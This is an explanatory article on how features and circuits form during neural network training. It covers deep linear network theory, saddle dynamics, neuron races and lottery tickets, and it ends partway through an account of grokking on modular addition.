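# How Features and Circuits Form During the Training of Neural Networks

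## What features and circuits are, and how their formation is observed

A *feature* is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as a curved edge in an image or the fact that the subject of a sentence is plural. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as producing the verb form "are" for a plural subject. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not design its features and circuits, which form during training. The study of how they form is part of *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that examines a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what the network computes.

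Researchers noticed interpretable parts in neural networks long before the field that studies them had a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this work back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons in a small network could come to encode interpretable properties of the concepts in its training data. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and detectors for more complex patterns in deeper layers. Work of this kind mostly describes networks after training, so studying how these parts form requires other methods.

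### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers with very many adjustable constants, called *weights*. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

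The weights start out random, and improving them requires a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. A language model takes in text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the context "I like my coffee with cream and". If the next token is "sugar", the loss is 0.69 for a model that gave it a probability of one half and 6.9 for a model that gave it one in a thousand.

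*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the average loss on the current batch of text, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. (Practical optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, but the idea is the same.) The Pythia language models, which supply much of the evidence on this subject, were trained for 143,000 such steps on batches of about 2.1 million tokens. The update rule doesn't specify any features to learn, such as curves or plurals. If a network develops a detector for plural subjects, the detector is the cumulative result of many small local corrections.

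### Inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and keeps one running vector at every position in the text, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, through a set of *attention heads* and through a block of neurons, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

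$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector from the stream at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector from the current position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the stream at the current position. In "The key to the cabinet", a head can use this to carry the fact that the word "key" is singular to "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies the nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result,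 back to the stream. The Pythia model with one billion parameters has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every attention head and MLP, so a researcher can delete or replace one component's output and run the rest of the network as before.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

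Much of the present vocabulary comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, who went through an image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron and made three claims:

- **Features** are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, that is, weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer (often just a single neuron).
- **Circuits** are features together with the weights that connect them, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
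- **Universality**: analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

They called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann correctly described what cells are but was badly wrong about how they form.

The evidence in *Zoom In* is strongest for simple visual features. Some InceptionV1 neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Their inputs come largely from earlier, cruder curve detectors, with positive weights where the orientations agree and negative weights where they are opposite. Olah and colleagues then set such weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and got neurons that behave much like the originals, which would be unlikely if their account were wrong.

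Other neurons fit the first claim less well. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such *polysemantic* neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons that each respond to five features could reflect 25 possible connections between features. The proposed cause is superposition, in which features share neurons. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for universality was only anecdotal. It was chiefly that curve detectors and a few other low-level features appeared in several image models.

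Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define it as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues define it in terms of concepts that people can interpret, and require that its activity both predict the concept and causally affect related behaviour. The choice of definition affects when a feature counts as formed. For example, if some direction separates singular from plural nouns early in training but no later layer uses it, the feature has not yet formed under the causal definition.

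A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to express another model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This can separate meanings that share a neuron. Much of the research on how features and circuits form doesn't use sparse autoencoders, because changes in the dictionary are hard to distinguish from changes in the model. A dictionary learned at one checkpoint fits others less well, and retraining the autoencoder with a new random seed can produce different features.

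### What a finished model leaves out

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most circuit studies look at one model, often at a single checkpoint. Such studies can explain why a model gave a certain output, but they do not answer the question Biderman and colleagues would ask instead: "why did the model develop this behavior?"

Naomi Saphra made the case earlier, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, with a function early in training but none now. It may also be a side effect that never had a function. Her best example comes from her own work, in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers with many random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that runs had got stuck in different regions of the loss surface.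 But the final models were equally consistent with one cluster holding slower runs that would join the other with more training. Intermediate checkpoints could distinguish between these explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, though some others did cross over to the better one.

A snapshot is also poor evidence of what caused a capability. If removing an attention head from the final model destroys a skill, the final model depends on that head, but the skill may have first developed through another mechanism. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found this in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, where two heads controlled subject-verb agreement early in training and a different head did so later. Someone who had only the final weights would have wrongly concluded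 that the skill began with the later head.

### Saved checkpoints

The basic way to observe how features and circuits form is to save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and run the same analysis on each. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released the suite of models that most studies use. Its 16 models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and another on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version received the same data in the same order. The suite includes tools that reconstruct the exact batch at any step, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up what the model was trained on in between.

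Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one at the random start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The models begin to give better than random answers around step 1,000, just as the gap between checkpoints widens to 1,000 steps. A circuit that takes 300 steps to form after that point shows up only as a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints.

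The original suite also has only one run per size and dataset, so a quirk of one run can be mistaken for a general pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, giving ten seeds per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints. A new seed changes the initial weights and the data order. It also changes the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. Training was mostly similar across seeds, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in the loss and finished with unusual accuracy. The set includes no larger models because van der Wal and colleagues chose to use their computing budget for more seeds.

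The main resource for larger and more modern models is the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release of data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of development, with a largest base model of 32 billion parameters. Ordinary open-weights releases contain only the final checkpoint. Olmo 3's coverage of early training looks thinner than Pythia's. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used about forty Olmo 3 checkpoints from three successive stages of training, but none between the random start and step 1,000, a range in which it used ten Pythia checkpoints.

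### Ablation, patching and two scores

At any one checkpoint, researchers test a component by changing its activity. *Ablation* removes the component by setting its activity to zero or to an average over many inputs. *Activation patching* copies its activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Ablation can show that a component is *necessary* for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, while patching can show that it is *sufficient*, meaning that changing that component alone changes the behaviour.

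Take a model that has read "The key to the cabinet" and has to choose between "is" and "are". Let the gap $G$ be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", and suppose it is 3, which makes "is" about 20 times as probable. (The real gaps that Yao and colleagues measured in Pythia models that had learned agreement were around 3.2 to 3.5.) On the paired sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", suppose the gap is −3. Now test one attention head:

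| Run | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "key" sentence, nothing changed | 3.0 | |
| "keys" sentence, nothing changed | −3.0 | |
| "key" sentence, head set to its average activity | 0.6 | necessity 0.8 |
| "key" sentence, head's activity copied from the "keys" run | −1.5 | sufficiency 0.75 |

Necessity is the share of the gap that ablation removes, (3 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. Without the head's signal, the model barely prefers one verb over the other. Sufficiency is the shift from patching divided by the shift from changing the sentence itself, (3 − (−1.5)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.75. Swapping this one head's activity makes "are" the likelier verb even though the subject in the sentence is still singular. Yao and colleagues average such gaps over many sentence pairs. They measure a circuit's size by finding the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that reaches 50% on both scores.

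The scores can differ for the same component. If a second head carries the same information, ablating the first might lower the gap only to 2.7, giving it a necessity of 0.1 even though it contributes to the prediction. Trott found this kind of redundancy in larger Pythia models. Conversely, a component that marks the subject's position, whether the subject is singular or plural, has the same activity in both sentences. Patching it therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero could ruin the prediction.

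"Sufficiency" has a second meaning in the literature. Barez and colleagues keep the proposed circuit intact, replace the activity of everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the gap in the example were then 2.1, the score would be 2.1 / 3 = 0.7. This score and the 0.75 above measure different things, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

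As Saphra points out, an intervention can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, which may account for part of the damage. All these tests share this weakness, though it is probably milder in patching, since the inserted activity at least comes from a real run.

### Interventions on training

Repeating an ablation at every checkpoint shows when in training a component matters. Trott and a co-author did this for attention heads that help Pythia models distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". Removing the heads did not hurt performance before the models could make this distinction, but did afterward. This is good evidence that the heads contribute at those later checkpoints, but weaker evidence that the skill appeared because the heads formed, since something else could have caused both.

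To test that, researchers have to change the training run. One way is to start several continuations from the same checkpoint, vary a single factor, and compare the results. In experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, degrading the data early in training left permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. The Pythia team retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a run after changing most masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and gender bias fell on a targeted benchmark. This result links the bias to the training data but doesn't show which circuits changed.

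A more direct method is to manipulate the network's activations during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) introduced software that clamps chosen activations to fixed values throughout training, by analogy with optogenetics, in which neuroscientists switch neurons on and off with light. Researchers can then hold one part of a circuit fixed and observe how the other parts form. Each such experiment requires at least part of a new training run, so controlled changes to training are rare at realistic scale, and the most detailed causal accounts of formation come from small networks.

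## How gradient descent picks out features one at a time

The most exact account of how features form comes from *deep linear networks*, which are too simple for practical use. They have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them, so their output is only a weighted sum of their inputs, which a single layer could also compute. But the extra layers change how the network learns. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Make Haste Slowly* that these networks are worth studying because depth adds nothing to what they can represent, so researchers can isolate its effect on learning.

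### The deep linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the whole course of training. They start from the table of correlations between every input and every output in the training data and use the singular value decomposition to split it into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has a strength $s$, which measures how much correlation the mode accounts for.

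Suppose a network has to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Animals share many properties that plants lack, so a strong mode separates animals from plants. Fewer properties distinguish a canary from a salmon, so the mode that separates them is weaker. In a linear network, these modes are the features that training can pick out.

Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the weights start out small and already lined up with the modes. The modes then don't interfere with each other, and each one behaves like a chain of two weights, $b$ into the hidden layer and $c$ out of it. The chain multiplies its input by $a = bc$. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$, which is zero when $a = s$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rates

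$$\tau \frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s-a), \qquad \tau \frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The rate for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. By the product rule, $a$ changes at the rate $(b^2 + c^2)(s-a)/\tau$. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, which makes $b^2 + c^2$ the same as $2a$:

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

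When $a$ is close to zero, learning is very slow even though the error is at its largest. It speeds up as $a$ grows and slows down again as $a$ approaches $s$. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \frac{s-a_0}{a_0}\, e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting value. The curve is halfway up when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

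With $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 3 gets halfway after about 1.33τ and a mode of strength 1 after about 3.45τ. For a network that has to learn both, the formulas give:

| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.5τ | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1τ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5τ | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2τ | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
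| 3τ | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The loss barely moves at first, drops steeply between 1τ and 1.5τ, and then levels off because the weak mode is still tiny. This second plateau is short here, but smaller initial weights lengthen both plateaus. Starting from one millionth instead of one thousandth moves the two halfway points to 2.49τ and 6.91τ. Each mode still takes as long as before to rise from 10% to 90% (about 0.7τ for the strong mode). The drops in the loss therefore don't get longer, and the curve looks more and more like a staircase as the initial weights shrink.

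With only one layer, the equation would be $\tau\, da/dt = s - a$, and every mode would reach half its final strength after 0.69τ, whatever that strength is. Both the initial delay and the strongest-first order therefore come from multiplying weights across layers. Saxe and colleagues pointed out that simulations of nonlinear networks also show long plateaus followed by rapid drops. This suggests that the same mechanism may operate there, but similar loss curves could have different causes, and much of the later theory is about whether the mechanism carries over to nonlinear networks.

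### Saddle points and interchangeable neurons

If $b$ and $c$ are both exactly zero, both rates are zero and training never starts. This point is a *saddle point*, where the loss is flat to first order but still falls in some direction, in this case when both weights increase together. A network with small initial weights starts near this saddle. Once it has learned the strongest mode, it is near another saddle, where that mode is fitted and the others are still near zero. Researchers call this *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Saxe and colleagues note that deep linear networks have saddles but no bad local minima, so their plateaus are temporary.

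*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) found similar saddles in a much wider class of networks. Its argument relies on symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. A hundred identical neurons can compute only what one neuron with larger outgoing weights could. Neurons can specialise only because their random initial weights differ slightly and training amplifies the differences, a process called *symmetry breaking*.

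A wider network can reproduce the best solution that a network with one hidden neuron can reach if all its other neurons' weights are zero. Every gradient is still zero at that point, so gradient descent would stay there. But the wider network could usually lower its loss by using a second neuron, so the point is a saddle. The same construction works with two neurons, three, and so on, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it also works for convolutional kernels and attention heads. They simulated six small architectures, including a simplified attention layer, and each one paused at a solution that needs only one unit before reaching one that needs two.

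*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) traces specialisation plateaus back to 1995, when two pairs of physicists (Biehl and Schwarze, and Saad and Solla) analysed small networks learning to imitate other networks. Zhang and colleagues add an explanation of what determines the way out of a saddle, which they find depends on the architecture.

In linear networks, the data determine which feature is learned first. Each neuron's weights along a mode grow exponentially, at a rate set by the mode's strength. Suppose the initial weights are around 0.001 and the two modes have strengths 3 and 1. By the time the weights along the strong mode have grown to about 1, those along the weak mode have only reached about 0.01. The whole layer then mostly represents a single feature, which is not tied to any particular neuron. If the two modes were equally strong,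 the network would learn them together, without a plateau in between.

In quadratic networks (whose neurons square their input) and in linear attention, the initial weights matter more. A unit's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, so small initial differences become large. If one unit starts at 0.0011 and another at 0.0010, and each grows at a rate equal to its squared size, the second is still at about 0.011 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% head start has become a ninetyfold lead. In this case, one neuron or head takes on the feature while the others stay small, and the random seed determines which one.

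The results about identical units and nested saddles are theorems that cover deep networks. The claim that training moves from one saddle to the next is less secure. Zhang and colleagues support it with heuristic arguments for two-layer networks whose units are simple polynomials in their weights.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned this picture into an algorithm that predicts when each drop in the loss will come and how large it will be. It applies to two-layer networks with very small initial weights, and works as follows:

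1. Every neuron starts out *dormant*: its weights are so small that it contributes almost nothing to the output. The *residual*, meaning the target minus the network's current output, is therefore just the target.
2. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the residual. The dormant neurons are too small to affect the residual or each other, so the loss stays flat.
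3. The neurons also grow, and better-correlated ones grow faster. The first to reach a size of about 1 becomes *active*.
4. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This is the drop.
5. The residual no longer contains whatever the active neurons have fitted. The remaining dormant neurons start from wherever they had got to and turn towards the best direction in the new residual, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

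The process ends when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a local minimum. Active neurons can become dormant again before then.

The correlation in step 2 is what Kunin and colleagues call a neuron's *utility*,

$$\mathcal{U}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\, r(x)\rangle\big]$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's output, $r(x)$ is the residual, and the average runs over the inputs. Neurons mostly turn before they grow because a neuron of size 0.001 needs at most a half-turn to line up with a direction, but has to grow a thousandfold to affect the output. In the simplest case its growth is exponential at a rate proportional to its utility. It then activates once its utility, added up over time, passes a threshold that depends on its initial size. A neuron that aligns early therefore has an advantage over one that ends up equally well aligned but gets there late.

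Step 5 also explains why the neurons don't all learn the same feature. Once the active neurons have fitted a feature, it disappears from the residual, and gradient descent no longer pushes any dormant neuron towards it.

The algorithm selects modes in a linear network from strongest to weakest, much as in the 2013 formulas. Kunin and colleagues also applied it to a small attention model. Each prompt contained example pairs of $x$ and $y$ related by a linear rule, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the model had to predict. The algorithm predicts that dormant heads align their keys and queries with the direction in which the inputs vary most, excluding directions that active heads already cover. The first head to activate learns to use that direction for the prediction, the loss drops, and the next head learns the next direction. The simulated training curves followed this prediction closely.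 For networks trained on modular addition, the algorithm predicts that periodic features appear in order of size.

The attention model, however, differs greatly from a language model. It has no softmax, the function that turns a head's matching scores into proportions, and most of its weights start at exactly zero and stay there. Kunin and colleagues proved that their algorithm matches gradient descent, but their proof covers only *diagonal* linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights, and only in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. For the other networks they rely on simulations, which agree well with the predictions.

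### A race between neurons

Which neuron activates first in step 3 depends on the directions of the random initial weights. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studied this in a more ordinary network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and the standard loss for binary classification.

Training examples for which a ReLU neuron outputs zero contribute nothing to its gradient. Pinson shows that the remaining examples define a target direction for the neuron's incoming weights, roughly the average example of one class minus the average example of the other, each weighted by the number of remaining examples in its class. Neurons whose weights start out pointing in similar directions respond to similar examples, so they get similar targets and their weights turn towards each other. Pinson found that the weights grow larger while they are still turning, whereas earlier work had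 treated turning as a separate stage that finishes before growth begins. Weights far from their target direction turn quickly and hardly grow, but those fairly close to it already grow noticeably.

Let $m$ be the neuron's size, the length of its incoming weight vector times that of its outgoing one, and let $\delta$ be the angle that remains between its incoming weights and the target. While the loss is still high,

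$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\, g \cos(\delta)\, m$$

where $\eta$ is again the learning rate and $g$ is a number that all the neurons in the group share, which depends on their examples and the current errors. If $\delta$ changes slowly, $m$ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\cos\delta$. Take two neurons of equal size, one 20 degrees from the target and the other 60 degrees. By the time the closer neuron has grown a thousandfold, the other has grown about fortyfold.

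As the leading neurons grow, they reduce the errors on the group's examples. This shrinks $g$ for every neuron in the group, so those that are still small stop growing before they catch up. Pinson calls this a race, and a separate one takes place in each group of neurons with a shared target. A more complex dataset has more target directions, so fewer neurons compete for each one and their final sizes differ less.

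Pinson tested this on small greyscale photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons and very small initial weights, and was trained on 200 images. At step 500, before the loss had dropped, a neuron's angle to its target predicted its final size very well, and even its angle at the random start predicted it fairly well. After training, so many neurons pointed in nearly the same direction that Pinson could merge them into 150 and raise the loss by only 0.1%.

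The pattern was weaker under more typical conditions. With initial weights of a conventional size, the plateau at the start disappeared and merging neurons did affect the loss. With ten times as many images, exponential growth was harder to see. Early angles still predicted final size in both cases, but less accurately.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pinson's title refers to an older idea about why some parts of a network matter more than others. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values, and trained the smaller network. It performed about as well as the full one, but only if it started from those original values. Their *lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a large random network contains a much smaller one that can learn the task alone, thanks to lucky initial weights. They also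 conjectured that gradient descent finds these lucky parts and makes them grow.

Pinson's work offers a mechanism for the conjecture, in which the lucky neurons are those that start out pointing closer to a useful direction than the others in their group. This would explain several earlier findings that Pinson lists. Researchers can identify winning tickets early in training, which makes sense if the race between neurons is mostly over before the loss drops. The signs of the initial weights matter more than their exact values, which fits if direction is what counts. And a ticket found on one dataset often works on a similar one, where the target directions should also be similar.

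Whether a neuron comes to matter depends on its initial weights, but also on the other neurons in its group and on what remains to be learned, which the lottery picture leaves out. Pinson gives two reasons why nobody can fully predict the outcome from one early moment. Some groups learn much later than others, so removing small neurons early may delete a group that hasn't started learning. The target directions can also shift once the loss falls, which gives some neurons a second chance. Pinson's photograph experiments track neuron sizes and merge neurons, but they don't test the lottery hypothesis directly, because that would require retraining the winning neurons alone from their original weights.

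Even a neuron whose initial weights happen to point closer to a feature than other neurons' weights do is probably far from being a working detector. Pinson's images have 1,024 pixels, and two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are typically within about two degrees of a right angle. Most of the neuron's alignment with the feature therefore has to come from training.

### Training that barely moves the features

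All of these accounts depend on small initial weights. Suppose the two-weight chain instead starts with both weights at 10, so that $a = 100$, and the target is 101. Each weight only has to grow to about 10.05, whereas in the earlier example with $s = 3$ each had to grow about 55-fold. The factor $2a$, which caused the plateau, goes from 200 to 202, so it is nearly constant and the error shrinks smoothly from the first step.

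Researchers call training *lazy* when the weights hardly move, and contrast it with *rich* or *feature-learning* training. In a large network, lazy training leaves the hidden neurons responding to nearly the same random mixtures of inputs as at the start, and only changes how the network combines their outputs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the network's width goes to infinity under a particular scaling of the weights. In that case, the initial weights fix a measure of similarity between inputs, and the network can only fit the data using that measure (a method known as kernel regression).

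Lazy networks can still learn the task, and they tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones because the fixed similarities favour simple functions. So learning easy patterns first is not, by itself, good evidence that a network is forming features one at a time. A researcher also has to check whether the network's internal representations changed.

Practical networks often fall between the two extremes, as Pinson's runs with conventional initial weights did, so the staircase picture probably describes them only approximately. However, the tendency of well-placed neurons to grow more seems to persist even where the equations are no longer accurate.

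### Deeper networks and less tidy data

Rawal and DeWeese worked out how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth nonlinear neurons. Its length depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. With two such layers, making their initial weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount of time to the plateau. With three, it makes the plateau about ten times longer, and with four, about a hundred times longer. In simulations with up to six small layers, they fitted one constant for each number of small layers and then closely predicted the remaining plateau lengths.

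They also found a case where features do not form one at a time. If the network has a single output, all the features in the target begin to grow together when training leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the data determine. When the weights are near zero, the network responds almost linearly, and only the average of input times target drives its learning. For a single output, that average is one direction. A linear network with one output likewise has only one mode to learn. Language models have many outputs, so this restriction wouldn't apply to them directly, but the theory doesn't cover what would happen instead, or what follows the first escape.

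Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the best way for a deep ReLU network to leave the initial saddle favours one direction in the deeper layers. The strongest direction in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong in layer 16. They suggest that such networks then move from saddle to saddle, but have not proved it.

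The theory also idealises the data and the training procedure. The original formulas assume uncorrelated inputs, but text inputs are correlated. Kunin and colleagues relaxed this assumption for linear networks, and their predictions held up in simulations with strongly uneven inputs. Most of the mathematics assumes infinitely small steps on the full dataset, while real training takes finite steps on random batches. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that these random, finite steps can erase structure inherited from the initial weights that smooth training would preserve. If so, a neuron's favourable initial weights may matter less in a long, noisy run than they do in the equations.

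Also, many real loss curves have no visible steps. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions. This is plausible, since thousands of S-curves with different halfway points would add up to one gradual decline. But lazy training would also produce a smooth curve, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the loss alone.

The loss can also hide progress when it stays flat. In a *parity* task, a network receives a string of bits and must determine whether the number of ones among a few particular bits is odd. With two or more relevant bits, no single bit correlates with the answer, so the linear signal that Rawal and DeWeese's theory relies on is absent. Ordinary networks still learn small parities, but the loss stays on a long plateau before dropping sharply. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts how Barak and colleagues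 traced this drop in 2022 to a signal inside the network that had been growing gradually throughout the plateau.

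## How a general algorithm comes to replace memorised answers

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic soon got every training example right but most other examples wrong, as one would expect if they had memorised their answers. After much more training, the networks began to get the unseen examples right too, often quite suddenly. This late improvement is called *grokking*. Accuracy barely changes for most of such a run, so an explanation has to come from what changes inside the network.

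The best-understood case is *modular addition*, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and keeping the remainder after dividing by $p$. Hours on a clock add this way with $p = 12$, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are only $p^2$ possible sums, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

### Addition on a circle

Networks that grok this task solve it with trigonometry. They place each number on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. For a whole-number *frequency* $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The computation has four steps:

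1. Turn the inputs into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. Multiply these to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle: $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$, and $\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which equals $\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$.
4. Do the same at a few other frequencies and add up the scores.

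A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens here when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so the right answer gets the top score. The sines and cosines are called *Fourier features*, after Fourier's method of writing any pattern as a sum of waves.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are exactly the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle. The scores are:

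| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough to pick out 2, but the others widen the margin. This matters more when $p$ is large. With $p = 113$ and only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998, so the network would need very large weights to separate them. With frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

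### Inside a network that grokked

Those five frequencies come from a real network, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read two numbers and an equals sign, and had to output the sum modulo $p = 113$. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 passes (*epochs*), using the whole training set at every step and strong *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy got close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

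The vectors that represented the input numbers had only six sizeable frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Ablations also indicated that the network relied on these five frequencies. Removing any of them from the output raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss halved. When they removed those ten directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

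Knowing the algorithm, they could define two progress measures and compute them throughout training:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the parts of the output scores that belong to the circuit's five key frequencies (and a constant), and deletes the rest. It falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.
- **Excluded loss** deletes the five key frequencies and keeps everything else, and is measured on the training examples. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

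They divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat, low | flat, high | starts to fall | rises |
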